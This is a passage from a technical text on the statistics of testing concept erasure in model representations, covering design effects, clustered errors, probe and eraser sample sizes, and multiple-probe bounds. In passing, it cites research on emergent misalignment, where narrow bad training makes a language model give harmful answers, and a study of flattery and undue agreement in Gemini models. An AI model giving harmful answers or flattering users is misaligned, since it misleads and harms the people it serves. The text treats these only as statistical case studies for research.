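An evaluator learns less from ten photographs of the same person than from photographs of ten people. If a probe misclassifies the person as a man in one photograph, it will probably make the same error in the others. The sample sizes given so far, such as 1.55/δ² for accuracy, assume independent examples, so a test set with related examples usually needs to be larger.

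This problem arises easily in tests on language models, because a model computes a vector for every *token*, a word or piece of a word. A thousand documents can supply a million labelled vectors. But the tokens in a document share an author, a topic and a style, and a probe that makes errors because of any of these will make similar errors throughout the document. Several answers to one prompt are related in the same way.

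### The design effect

Suppose the test set consists of G independent groups, such as documents or people, with m examples in each. Each of the probe's answers scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, is the correlation between the scores of two examples from the same group. It is 0 when scores from the same group are no more alike than scores from different groups, and 1 when the probe gets each group either all right or all wrong.

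Let σ² be the variance of one score, which is about 0.25 for a near-chance probe on balanced data. The variance of a group's total score has m terms of σ², one for each example, and m(m − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Adding up the variances of the G group totals and dividing by n² gives the variance of the accuracy over all n = Gm examples:

$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

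Survey statisticians call the factor in brackets the *design effect*. Dividing n by it gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent examples that would give an equally precise estimate.

With 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each and ρ = 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.01 = 10.99, so the million tokens carry about as much information as 91,000 independent ones. If no concept information is left, the smallest excess accuracy the evaluator can exclude with 80% power is 0.41 percentage points, compared with 0.12 if the tokens were independent.

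Modest differences between documents are enough to produce a correlation of 0.01. For a near-chance probe, this correlation means that the underlying accuracy varies from document to document with a standard deviation of √(0.01 × 0.25), or 5 percentage points.

With the same correlation, adding tokens to each document soon stops helping, while adding documents keeps helping:

| Documents | Tokens per document | Total tokens | Effective sample size |
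|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 9,200 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 million | 91,000 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 million | 99,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 million | 503,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 million | 910,000 |

The effective sample size cannot exceed G/ρ, which is 100,000 for the thousand documents. Excluding an excess of 0.001 takes about 1.5 million independent examples, which at this correlation means more than 15,000 documents, however long they are.

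Unequal group sizes reduce the effective sample size further. If half of the million tokens come from ten books and the other half from 990 short documents, the effective sample size at the same ρ falls to about 3,900, because the ten books dominate the average. Giving every document equal weight raises it to about 84,000, but the result is then the accuracy in an average document rather than on an average token.

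### When the concept is constant within a document

Whether a token is a noun changes from word to word, but the gender of a biography's subject is the same for every token in it. A label that stays constant within a text can make the correlation much larger.

Suppose a probe has no information about the concept, but its predictions depend on each document's style, so that it predicts "yes" for 70% of the tokens in half the documents and 30% in the other half. If half the tokens in every document have the concept, the probe is still 50% accurate in each document. If the concept is constant within documents, the probe is 70% accurate in some and 30% in others. Then ρ is 0.16, and the million tokens give only as much precision as about 6,200 independent ones.

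In the extreme case, the probe's output is the same for every token in a document, so ρ is 1 and the million tokens count as 1,000 examples. Excluding an excess of 0.01 would then take about 15,500 documents. If only 5% of documents have the concept, the 1,000 documents provide 50 positive examples, however many tokens they contain.

A concept that is constant within a document also affects the choice of tolerance, because someone could combine the evidence from all the document's tokens. If a probe is right on 51% of tokens and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 1,000 tokens identifies the concept about 74% of the time, so a small leak per token can be a large leak per document. An evaluator who cares about leakage per document should test one combined score for each document.

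### Clustered errors in language-model evaluation

Researchers who evaluate language models have the same problem with benchmarks that ask several questions about one passage. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which social scientists developed for grouped data. For scores s with average s̄, the formula amounts to

$$\text{SE} = \frac1n\sqrt{\sum_{\text{groups}}\Bigl(\sum_{\text{examples in group}}(s-\bar s)\Bigr)^2}.$$

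The formula adds the deviations within each group before squaring them, so deviations in the same direction make the standard error larger. The evaluator does not need to know ρ, and the groups can differ in size. With one example per group, the formula gives the ordinary standard error.

In results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that clustering multiplied the standard error by 3.05 on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and by 1.88 on MGSM, which has the same maths questions in several languages. The corresponding design effects are 9.3 and 3.5. On RACE-H, another reading benchmark, clustering raised the standard error by only 10%.

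Miller also calculates how much asking a model the same question repeatedly reduces the variance. If the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, four answers per question halve the variance, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds. In the design-effect formula, ρ is 1/3, so each question is worth at most three independent answers.

Measured correlations differ widely. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery and undue agreement in Google's Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. Responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.171, so the full set held only as much information as about 1,716 independent responses, and the published confidence intervals should have been 2.3 times as wide.

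*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) estimated a correlation of 0.74 for GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of each maths problem from a template. A model's score on 100 problems varied with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates. The correlation was only about 0.04 for SWE-bench Verified, whose coding tasks come from 12 software repositories. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories gave only about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

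The correlation on SWE-bench also varied by system, from 0.007 to 0.073 for most of those Qiu tested. Anyone evaluating an eraser should likewise estimate ρ from the probe's own answers, because ρ is not a fixed property of the documents.

### Splitting and resampling whole groups

Each group should stay within one part of the data. If tokens from one document appear in both the probe's training set and the test set, the probe can learn to identify the document and output its label. It may then score above chance even if it could not predict the concept in a new document.

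If the eraser's fitting data and the test set share documents, the test will understate how much concept information is left. A LEACE-type eraser equalises the class means in its fitting data, so other tokens from the same documents will show less concept information than tokens from new documents.

The right group may be broader than it looks. Qiu initially split the GSM-Symbolic templates within each difficulty level, but one original question can have templates at several levels, so between 28 and 37 questions ended up on both sides of each split. Qiu repeated the analysis with whole questions kept together, which barely changed the main estimate of ρ. Similarly, in an erasure test, photographs from one session may belong to the same person, and several documents may share an author.

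To find an upper confidence bound, the evaluator can use a *cluster bootstrap*. For a test set with 1,000 documents, it works like this:

1. Draw 1,000 documents at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep every token from each drawn document, and recalculate the probe's excess accuracy or AUC.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the 95th percentile of the results as the upper bound.

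Resampling individual tokens would treat them as independent and give a bound that is too low. The probe stays fixed throughout, so the bound accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of test documents.

Miller advises researchers to report the number of groups next to the number of questions. Similarly, an erasure paper that tests a million tokens should state how many documents the tokens came from. Readers can then calculate the worst case by treating each document as one example.

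### Too few groups

The cluster bootstrap can only reuse groups that are already in the test set. If there are ten and they happen to be alike, it will underestimate how much new groups could differ. Qiu measured how often its 95% intervals contained the true score:

| Test | Groups | Intervals containing the true score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 maths problems | 50 templates | 97% |
| 100 maths problems | 20 templates | 93% |
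| 100 maths problems | 10 templates | 85% |
| 40 coding tasks | 8 repositories | 91% |
| 40 coding tasks | 4 repositories | 82% |
| 40 coding tasks | 2 repositories | 53% |
| 40 coding tasks | 1 repository | 0% |

With one repository, every resample is identical and the interval has no width.

Clustered standard errors also tend to be too small when there are few groups. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a standard minimum of about 50 groups from the econometrics literature. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) warns that even with many groups, intervals can be badly wrong when one or a few groups are much larger than the rest. The cluster jackknife, which recalculates the result with each group left out in turn, tends to be more reliable in such cases.

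Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, 2025) object to Miller's reliance on normal approximations for small benchmarks. They simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions and found that both ordinary and clustered intervals contained the true accuracy too rarely. A Bayesian model that allowed for differences between groups was the only method they tried that stayed accurate. Their simulations included accuracies close to 0% and 100%, where normal intervals are least reliable, so these intervals should work better for a near-chance probe. But the warning still applies to a test with thousands of tokens if they come from only a few dozen documents.

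An evaluator with few test groups can estimate ρ from other data, such as a large set of validation documents, and multiply the ordinary standard error by the square root of the design effect. When Qiu did this with separate pilot data, the intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time on the maths problems and 94% to 95% of the time on the coding tasks, even with a single repository. This only works if the groups in the other data resemble those in the test.

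### A claim of absence based on 195 rows

Correcting for related examples often leaves a large effect intact. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026), a test of safety filters for image generators, has 10,709 prompts based on 1,452 underlying harms. Averaging related prompts before the analysis changed its main result only from 0.82 to 0.80, which remained highly significant. The correction matters more for a claim that an effect is negligible, because that claim depends directly on the width of the interval.

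Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives an example from work close to concept erasure. In emergent misalignment, training a model on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, makes it give harmful answers on unrelated topics. Nadaf removed a direction linked to a misaligned persona from a language model's weights and tested whether this reduced the model's preference for misaligned answers more than its ability to portray bad characters.

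Before the run, Nadaf set an equivalence band of ±0.4 standard deviations for the difference between the two reductions. The 95% interval, from −0.334 to 0.139, lay inside the band, so by this calculation any selective effect was smaller than 0.4 standard deviations. The smallest detectable effect was 0.335.

But the calculation treated every row as independent. The 195 misalignment rows came from only 75 prompts, each paired with two or three alternative harmless answers, and the 120 bad-character rows came from 24 items, each presented in five ways. When Nadaf used prompts as the unit instead, the interval extended outside the band and the smallest detectable effect rose above 0.4. Nadaf therefore kept only the weaker conclusion that the test had not detected a selective effect. The detectable effect grows with the square root of the design effect, so a design effect of about 1.4 is enough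 to raise it from 0.335 past 0.4.

A positive result in the same study also became less certain when Nadaf counted prompts instead of rows. Preventing the model from changing certain weight directions during training lowered its preference for misaligned answers. Counting prompts gave a larger estimated reduction, but p rose from 0.033 to 0.052.

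## How much data do the eraser and the probe need first?

The sample sizes so far are for testing a fixed probe on vectors from a fixed eraser. But the eraser and the probe each learn from their own training sample, and a larger test set doesn't make up for a training sample that is too small. An eraser fitted on too few examples leaves some of the concept in new vectors, and a probe trained on too few examples fails to detect what is left.

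### What a linear eraser leaves in new vectors

A LEACE-type eraser removes the direction that separates the two class means, but it has to estimate that direction. He and colleagues roughly calculate what the estimation error leaves behind. They work in *whitened coordinates*, which rescale the vectors so that, within each class, the directions are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of about 1. The distance between the class means in these coordinates is the separation the best linear probe could reach.

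Let v be the true difference between the class means. Suppose the eraser learns from n examples of d numbers each, and a share π of the examples have the concept. Its estimate of v is v + e, where e is random error. Each coordinate of e has variance 1/(nπ) from the positives plus 1/(n(1 − π)) from the negatives, for a total of 1/(nπ(1 − π)).

The eraser deletes everything along v + e. The true difference v equals (v + e) − e, and the first part disappears completely. What survives is the part of −e at right angles to the deleted direction. It has d − 1 coordinates, so its squared length is about

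$$r^2 \approx \frac{d-1}{n\,\pi(1-\pi)}.$$

The formula no longer depends on the concept's original strength. This holds only when v is much longer than e, because deleting a direction can never make the remaining difference longer than v. In the rarest group of He and colleagues' X-rays, where a variant of LEACE was fitted with about 100 positives, the formula implies an AUC of 0.98, but their linear probe got 0.651.

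If the scores are normal, a linear probe pointed exactly along the leftover difference has an AUC of Φ(r/√2). For balanced classes:

| Numbers per vector (d) | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 | n = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.597 | 0.531 | 0.510 |
| 768 | 0.652 | 0.549 | 0.516 |
| 4,096 | 0.817 | 0.613 | 0.536 |

BERT's vectors have 768 numbers, so fitting LEACE on 10,000 of them could leave enough concept information for a probe to reach an AUC of about 0.65, even though the class means in the fitting sample are exactly equal after erasure. Many larger language models use vectors with 4,096 numbers or more.

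Keeping this reference AUC within δ of chance takes about 0.32(d − 1)/δ² fitting examples when the classes are balanced. With d = 768, that is 98,000 examples for a tolerance of 0.05 and 2.4 million for 0.01. The AUC test needs 2.06/δ² examples, which grows at the same rate as δ shrinks, but at this dimension the eraser needs almost 120 times as many. A rare concept raises the number of fitting examples by the same prevalence multiplier as before. With 100,000 fitting examples, the reference AUC is 0.612 at 5% prevalence, compared with 0.549 for balanced classes.

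If the fitting vectors come from a few thousand documents or people, vectors from the same source are related, so the n in the formula lies between the number of sources and the number of vectors.

He et al. use the formula only as a rough upper reference because it assumes the probe already knows the leftover direction. A real attacker has to estimate that direction from labelled data and gets it partly wrong.

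### 85 pairs of facial attributes

He and colleagues measured the leftover information on CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities, labeled for 40 attributes such as smiling or wearing a necktie. They used photographs of a fifth of the people to explore the data and form their hypotheses. They did not look at the 161,840 photographs of the other 8,142 people until the main experiment.

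They tested 85 pairs of attributes. In each pair, one attribute is the concept to erase and the other is a task that the vectors should still support. Four image models (CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE) turned each photograph into 768 numbers. He and colleagues divided the people into five folds and used each fold in turn as the test set. They split everything by person, so no one's photographs appeared in two parts of the same run. The split percentages give approximately these sizes:

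| Use | Photographs per run | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the eraser | 93,000 | 57.6% |
| Training the probes | 23,000 | 14.4% |
| Validation | 13,000 | 8% |
| Testing | 32,000 | 20% |

Linear probes had an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser. On new people, they averaged 0.538 to 0.554, while neural networks with two hidden layers averaged 0.863 to 0.903.

The in-sample score was perfect in all 1,700 combinations of pair, fold and image model. It would also have been perfect if He and colleagues had fitted LEACE on 2,000 photographs and left far more concept information behind, so it can't be used to bound how much remains.

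The scores on new people show that an eraser may leave too much information to meet a tolerance. Suppose an evaluator will accept an excess AUC of 0.03 from a linear probe. The average true excess in this experiment is probably about 0.04 or more, so a larger test set would make failure more certain. The evaluator needs a better eraser, and which kind depends on the probe. More fitting data should lower the linear probe's AUC but would do little about the neural network, which uses differences between the classes that LEACE is not designed to remove.

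Someone releasing a fixed collection can also fit the eraser on the released vectors themselves. When He and colleagues tried this with their X-rays, the linear probe's AUC fell from 0.608 to 0.564 within one diagnosis group and from 0.604 to 0.530 within the other.

### What a small training set hides from the probe

A linear probe has the same problem as the eraser, since it also has to estimate the direction between two class means. Let s be the true separation in the erased vectors, and suppose the probe trains on N examples, half from each class. In whitened coordinates, each coordinate of its estimated direction has an error variance of 4/N. The squared length of the estimate is therefore about s² + 4d/N, of which only s² is signal. Projecting the two classes onto this direction gives a separation of about

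$$\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + 4d/N}}.$$

*Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* takes an equivalent formula from a review of Soviet research on classifiers. The formula assumes that the vectors are normally distributed and that the probe uses their true covariance. It becomes exact as d and N grow in proportion.

The table below shows results for d = 768 and a true separation of 0.2. The last column is the number of balanced test examples needed to detect the probe's excess AUC with 80% power.

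| Training examples (N) | AUC the probe reaches | Test examples needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.506 | 50,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.519 | 5,600 |
| 100,000 | 0.542 | 1,150 |
| Unlimited | 0.556 | 650 |

With 10,000 training examples, the probe finds only about a third of the excess AUC that a linear probe could reach. An evaluator with a tolerance of 0.03 and 17,500 test examples would have an 80% chance of concluding that the excess is below 0.03. That would be true of this probe, but a better-trained one would find an excess of 0.056.

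The formula also works in reverse, from the trained probe's excess AUC to the best linear probe's. If a test puts the trained probe's excess below 0.01, the best linear probe could still have an excess of about 0.040 if the trained probe had 10,000 training examples, or about 0.023 if it had 100,000. These conversions depend on the normal model and ignore chance variation in training, so they are a guide to interpreting a result, not a confidence bound. Readers still need to know the size of the probe's training set, as well as the test set, to interpret an erasure result.

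Real probes usually do worse, because they must also estimate the covariance. When N is close to d, that estimate becomes very unstable, and the same paper cites a proof that a standard linear classifier can then perform terribly. One remedy is to ignore the correlations between coordinates, as a naive Bayes classifier does. Neural-network probes have even more to learn, and *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) lists the need for more training data as a drawback of larger probes.

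An evaluator can check for this problem by training the probe on half its data and then on all of it. While N is well below 4d/s² (76,800 in this example), doubling the training set raises the excess AUC by up to 41%. Going from 5,000 to 10,000 examples raises it from 0.014 to 0.019. If the score is still rising at the largest N, it is a poor estimate of the best attainable score. But a difference of 0.005 is hard to detect without tens of thousands of test examples, so a flat curve on a small test set doesn't rule out the problem.

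A planted signal is a more direct check. The evaluator shifts the erased vectors of one class by a small known amount in a random direction, for example to create a separation of 0.2, then trains the probe as usual. If the probe's score barely changes, the probe would also have missed a real leak of that size.

### The eraser's error and the probe's error together

The two formulas combine neatly. An eraser fitted on n examples leaves a separation of about r. A linear probe trained on N examples of the same kind then reaches about

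$$r\sqrt{\frac{N}{N+n}},$$

whatever the number of dimensions. A probe with as many examples as the eraser had gets 71% of the reference separation, and a probe with a tenth as many gets 30%.

In the CelebA experiment, the probes had a quarter as many photographs as the eraser, so their AUC should exceed 0.5 by about 45% as much as the reference AUC does. If the photographs were independent, the reference AUC would be 0.551 for an attribute that half the photographs have, and the trained probe's AUC would be about 0.523. For an attribute with 5% prevalence, the rarest that He and colleagues allowed, they would be 0.616 and 0.552. The averages that He and colleagues report, 0.538 to 0.554, are near the upper end of the range predicted for the trained probe.

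The agreement is closer than one would expect from such a crude model. Each person appears in about 20 photographs, so the eraser's effective sample size was somewhere between 4,700 (the number of people) and 93,000 (the number of photographs), which would raise the predictions. Linear probes can also reach an AUC above 0.5 when the class means are equal. But sampling error in the eraser is large enough to explain much of what the linear probes detected.

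The linear result therefore depends on how much data He and colleagues gave their probes. An attacker with 93,000 labelled photographs instead of 23,000 would reach 71% of the reference separation, making the excess AUC about 1.6 times as large.

### Detecting a leak takes less data than learning to exploit it

*Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* examines how much statistical power researchers lose when they split their data in half, train a linear classifier on one half, and test whether its accuracy on the other half beats chance. One might expect a severe loss when the dimension d is high, because a good classifier needs a number of examples proportional to d, while the best test for a difference in means needs only about √d.

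The accuracy test also needs only about √d examples. A classifier with a slight edge over chance is enough if the test set is large enough to detect that edge. With little training data, the probe's separation is close to s²√(N/4d), and the number of test examples needed is inversely proportional to the square of that separation. The product of the training and test set sizes therefore has to grow in proportion to d, so each can grow as √d.

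An 80% chance of detection at the 5% level requires about 25√d/s² labels in total, or roughly 17,000 when d = 768 and s = 0.2. With the same values, training a probe that reaches even 71% of the true separation would take 76,800 labels. If the vectors had four times as many dimensions, detection would need twice as many labels and training the probe would need four times as many.

The published 2021 version of *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing*, by Kim, Ramdas and colleagues, shows that the split-sample accuracy test has a relative efficiency of 1/√π, or about 0.56, in this high-dimensional setting. It therefore needs about 1.8 times as many examples as the best test. Simple linear classifiers lose efficiency by the same factor when the covariance is unknown, compared with the corresponding tests of means. The loss is smaller when the data have heavier tails.

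Some of this loss comes from reducing each prediction to right or wrong. *Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression* (2018) compares Hotelling's T² with two accuracy tests and a test based on a regression of the label on the vector. In its simulations, both accuracy tests had less power than Hotelling's test, and the regression test matched it. Its theory gives the same result for large samples with a fixed number of dimensions.

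Kim and colleagues recommend a purpose-built test when data are scarce and the researcher can say what kind of difference to look for, and a flexible classifier when data are plentiful and the difference is hard to specify. Linear erasure fits the first case because the remaining information that matters is a difference in means. Nonlinear erasure is closer to the second case.

An evaluator can estimate the best linear probe's performance without training a probe. *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime* (2018) shows that, for suitably scaled d-dimensional data, a number of examples proportional to √d is enough to estimate how much of a label's variance the best linear function could explain. Finding that function takes a number proportional to d.

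In whitened coordinates, subtracting 4d/N from the squared distance between the two sample means removes the amount that chance alone would add. With 40,000 balanced examples and d = 768, this estimate could typically exclude a best linear excess AUC of about 0.029 if nothing is left. Splitting the same examples evenly between training and testing a probe could exclude about 0.034. The gain is modest and depends on knowing the covariance, but the result applies to the linear information in the vectors rather than to one trained probe.

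### Dividing a fixed number of labels

Suppose an evaluator already has an eraser and wants to divide the remaining labels between training a linear probe and testing it. To maximise the chance of detecting a leak, the best share for training depends on how far the budget is from 4d/s². For d = 768 and s = 0.2:

| Labels available | Best share for training the probe |
|---|---|
| 20,000 | 47% |
| 100,000 | 40% |
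| 1 million | 21% |

Splitting the labels evenly between training and testing the probe is a good default for small leaks. When there are very many labels, part of them is enough to estimate the probe's direction well, and the rest are more useful in the test set.

Someone who wants to report successful erasure has a reason to move labels from training to testing. This weakens the probe and narrows the confidence interval, and both effects make a pass more likely. The bound on the probe's excess gets smaller, but it supports a weaker claim about the vectors. An evaluator can remove this incentive by fixing the probe's training size and the tolerance in advance.

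If the concern is privacy, the amount of data a realistic attacker would have is a sensible guide to the size of the probe's training set. In He and colleagues' scenario, a hospital that receives shared vectors trains a model on its own patients' records and applies it to other patients. A probe trained on 5,000 examples is a poor substitute for the model a hospital could train on 50,000.

He and colleagues also set minimum sizes before running their experiment, such as 30 examples of each class for training a probe. Minimums like this prevent degenerate fits but do not ensure a capable probe. If the true separation were 0.2, a linear probe on 768 numbers trained with 30 positives and any number of negatives would have an AUC of about 0.502.

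The eraser should get priority for labeled examples, because the examples it uses reduce the leak, while the rest only measure it. He and colleagues gave the eraser four times as many photographs as the probes. That ratio is reasonable for making a good eraser, but it leaves the probes with less than half of the separation that a fully informed attacker could use.

Cross-validation lets an evaluator use every example for testing. By rotating five folds, He and colleagues got test scores for all 161,840 photographs. But each fold has its own eraser and probes, so the average score describes the fitting procedure rather than a single eraser. An eraser refitted on all the data for release will probably leave less concept information behind, but it will not have been tested. He and colleagues also note that their confidence intervals leave out the variation from retraining the probes.

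### Judging erasure by training accuracy

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2025), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, propose checking the probe's accuracy on its own training data. They argue that if a sufficiently flexible probe can't fit even the labels it has seen, the two classes must overlap. Obliviator is a nonlinear eraser that transforms the vectors in many small steps, each meant to reduce their statistical dependence on the concept. They trained a network with five hidden layers to predict gender from BERT vectors of the *Bias in Bios* biographies at successive stages of erasure. Its training and test accuracy both fell, and training accuracy ended near chance.

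A test score gives only a lower limit on the best attainable score, because another probe might do better. Training accuracy can give an upper limit. On a large sample, the linear classifier with the highest true accuracy will score close to that accuracy, and the linear classifier that fits the sample best will score at least as high. So if the best fit gets only 53% of a large balanced sample right, no linear classifier can have a true accuracy much above 53%. The same holds for any other fixed family of classifiers.

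The argument depends on the best fit, which training may not find. Akbari and colleagues report that after erasure with a simpler one-step version of their method, neural-network probes scored at chance, but a support vector machine, another type of nonlinear classifier, got around 80%. When they reduced the number of dimensions first, the neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine. They concluded that the networks had failed because they were hard to train rather than because the information was gone. Difficulty in training could also explain a low training accuracy, and a planted signal would help to distinguish this from missing information.

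The sample also has to be very large relative to the probe's flexibility. Any probe fits some noise, so its training accuracy is above chance even when the vectors contain nothing about the concept. A linear probe on 768 numbers gets about 61% of 10,000 coin-flip training labels right. Bringing that down to 51% takes about 1.2 million examples, and a neural network can fit far more noise than a linear probe. An evaluator can measure this effect by training the same probe on shuffled labels. Akbari and colleagues write that with finitely many points in a high-dimensional space, some classifier can probably always overfit, so the probe's flexibility "must be chosen reasonably", which leaves a good deal to the evaluator's judgement.

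Finally, the training examples must be new to the eraser, or LEACE would pass a linear version of this check automatically.

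## What changes when many probes are tried, and can all of them be bounded?

Evaluators often test the same erased vectors with several probes, since one may find information that another misses. Suppose an evaluator trains M probes and fixes them all before using the test set. Claiming that at least one probe beats chance then requires a statistical correction for the number of probes, but claiming that none has an excess of δ or more does not.

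### Claiming that some probe beats chance

If 20 probes know nothing about the concept and make independent errors, at least one will look significant at the 5% level about 64% of the time. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the error rate by the number of tests. Each of the 20 probes must then be significant at the 0.25% level, so 2.807 replaces 1.645 in the calculation. Detecting a probe with an excess accuracy of δ with 80% power takes

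$$n = \frac{(2.807+0.842)^2\times 0.25}{\delta^2}\approx\frac{3.33}{\delta^2}.$$

For an excess of 0.01, that is 33,300 examples instead of 15,500. The requirement for AUC grows by the same factor, about 2.15. Further probes add little, and even 1,000 probes need only 5.6/δ² examples.

The evaluator can avoid the correction by choosing the most promising probe on validation data and testing only that one. This is an efficient way to demonstrate a leak, but an upper bound for the chosen probe doesn't cover the other probes.

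### Claiming that no probe exceeds the tolerance

To claim that every probe stays below δ, the evaluator gives each one its own equivalence test at the ordinary 5% level, and all of them must pass. Equivalently, the largest of the M upper confidence bounds must be below δ. That largest bound is a valid 95% bound for the best probe on the list, and the proof takes two lines:

1. Let probe j have the largest true excess. The largest bound is at least as high as probe j's own bound, so it can be too low only if probe j's bound is too low.
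2. Probe j's bound is an ordinary bound for one fixed probe, so it is too low at most 5% of the time.

The evaluator does not need to know which probe is j, and the probes' errors may be related in any way.

Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. The two one-sided tests procedure is another example, because it also requires every test to succeed. In *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn's “Blood Simple”* (Berger and Senn, 2014), Berger distinguishes intersection-union tests from the union-intersection method, which needs a stricter level for each test. US drug regulators make the same distinction. According to *FDA explains how to use secondary endpoints in clinical trials*, a summary of US guidance by the law firm Hogan Lovells, a trial needs no adjustment if a drug must succeed on both of two measures, although the trial becomes more likely to miss a real benefit. If success on any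 one measure is enough, the researchers need a plan for controlling false positives.

A correction is needed again if the evaluator reports only the probes that pass. Suppose 20 probes each have an excess of exactly δ and make independent errors. Each passes 5% of the time, so the evaluator has a 64% chance of getting at least one false pass.

Requiring every probe to pass costs power. If 20 independent probes all have zero excess and each test has 80% power, all 20 pass only about 1% of the time. For an 80% chance that all of them pass, each test needs about 98.9% power. For a tolerance of 0.01 on balanced data:

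| Probes | Examples to detect one probe with an excess of 0.01, with correction | Examples to show that every probe is below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,500 | 15,500 |
| 5 | 25,100 | 28,100 |
| 20 | 33,300 | 38,700 |
| 100 | 42,700 | 50,400 |

The last column assumes that the probes' errors are independent. Probes trained on the same data tend to make similar mistakes, which reduces the number of examples needed. If 20 probes always gave identical answers, 15,500 examples would be enough.

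### Twelve more attacks on one eraser

In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham tried several kinds of probe on the same erased vectors. Their eraser turns each vector into a code of 512 numbers. During training, a decoder learns to rebuild the original vector from the code and the concept label, while a penalty discourages dependence between the code and the concept.

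Their main probe is a neural network with five hidden layers, which was the strongest in their search. Because one family of probes may miss what another detects, they added a four-layer network with three random starts, a kernel support vector machine with seven settings, and a nearest-neighbour classifier with two. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each vector the most common label among the training vectors closest to it. They ran these probes on the biographies and on two collections of tweets, where the concept is African-American or Standard American English, a proxy for race:

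| Probe | Biographies | Tweets labelled for mentions | Tweets labelled for sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority guess | 53.7% | 50.1% | 63.1% |
| Four-layer network | 55.6% | 52.9% | 64.1% |
| Kernel classifier | 54.3% | 56.0% | 63.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8% | 57.3% | 62.4% |

On the biographies, the probes scored between 0.6 and 3.1 points above the majority guess. The highest score, from the nearest-neighbour probe, rules out a pass at a tolerance of 0.03 for the whole list, because an upper bound always lies above the observed excess. With a few thousand independent test biographies, the same scores would support a tolerance of 0.05 for all three families, provided that each score comes from the family's strongest setting. The 3.1-point excess would also show that some information about gender is left, since it would be significant even after a correction for twelve attempts.

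The scores can't be used to bound what other kinds of probe would find. The ranking of the three families changes from one dataset to the next, so it gives little basis for guessing how a fourth would do. Nearest neighbours had about 2.5 times the network's excess accuracy on the tweets labelled for mentions, but did worse than the majority guess on those labelled for sentiment. Similarly, according to *LEACE*, researchers who fitted nonlinear erasers against one type of kernel found that the erasers did not protect well against other types.

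In their main evaluation, Simai and colleagues trained each network probe three times and reported the highest accuracy. This is cautious because it tends to raise the reported leakage, so it needs no correction. They also trained each eraser with five random seeds and reported the seed with the best trade-off between task accuracy and leakage, which tends to lower the reported leakage. If they compared the seeds on test data, the chosen seed may have looked best by chance. A bound for that eraser should then allow for five attempts by using a multiplier of 2.326 instead of 1.645.

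### Infinitely many probes

The largest-bound argument also works for an infinite family, such as all linear classifiers on 768 numbers. As with the training-accuracy check, the evaluator finds the classifier in the family that best fits a labelled sample the eraser has not seen. That classifier's accuracy on the sample plus 1.645 standard errors is a 95% upper bound on the accuracy of every classifier in the family.

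*Uniform bounds* show how much of the best fit's accuracy could be noise, by limiting how far the sample accuracy of any classifier in the family can stray from its true accuracy. For a list of M classifiers, Hoeffding's inequality implies that, with 95% confidence, none of them scores above its true accuracy by more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(M/0.05)}{2n}}.$$

An infinite family can still label n examples in only finitely many ways, and the number of possible labellings takes over the role of M. It depends on the family's *VC dimension*, V, which is the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers on d numbers, V is d + 1. The number of labellings is at most (en/V)^V when n is at least V, and one standard version of the bound then gives a margin of

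$$\sqrt{\frac{32}{n}\left(V\ln\frac{en}{V}+\ln 160\right)}.$$

Apart from the constant and the logarithm, this is √(V/n), so the sample has to grow in proportion to the capacity of the family.

The guarantee is very loose because it has to hold for the worst possible distribution and the proof introduces large constant factors. Under the guarantee, getting the margin down to 0.01 for linear classifiers on 768 numbers takes about 4 billion examples. In practice, a linear probe's accuracy on coin-flip labels falls to 51% with about 1.2 million examples.

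For neural networks, the guarantee is usually too loose to be useful. A network's VC dimension is at least roughly its number of weights. The five-layer probe that Simai and colleagues used has about 132,000 weights, and the *Bias in Bios* training set has 258,370 biographies. Even without the constant and the logarithm, the margin is √(132,000/258,370), or 0.71, which is more than the largest possible excess on balanced data. A network of this size can also memorise many of the labels, so the accuracy of its best fit gives no useful bound either.

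The best predictor in a manageable family may also fall short of the best possible predictor. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains that guarantees for estimation within a family hold for every distribution, but no such guarantees exist for how quickly a growing sequence of families approaches the best possible predictor. Without further assumptions, that convergence can be arbitrarily slow.

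### Why no sample bounds the best possible probe

Suppose each erased vector contains one of a trillion equally common codes, and the evaluator has 100,000 labelled examples. The chance that no code appears twice is 99.5%. If gender is independent of the code, no probe can do better than 50%. If instead a coin flip fixed the gender of each code, a probe that contains the full table of codes and genders is always right. As long as no code repeats, the sample looks the same in both cases, because either way it is a list of different codes with labels that resemble coin flips.

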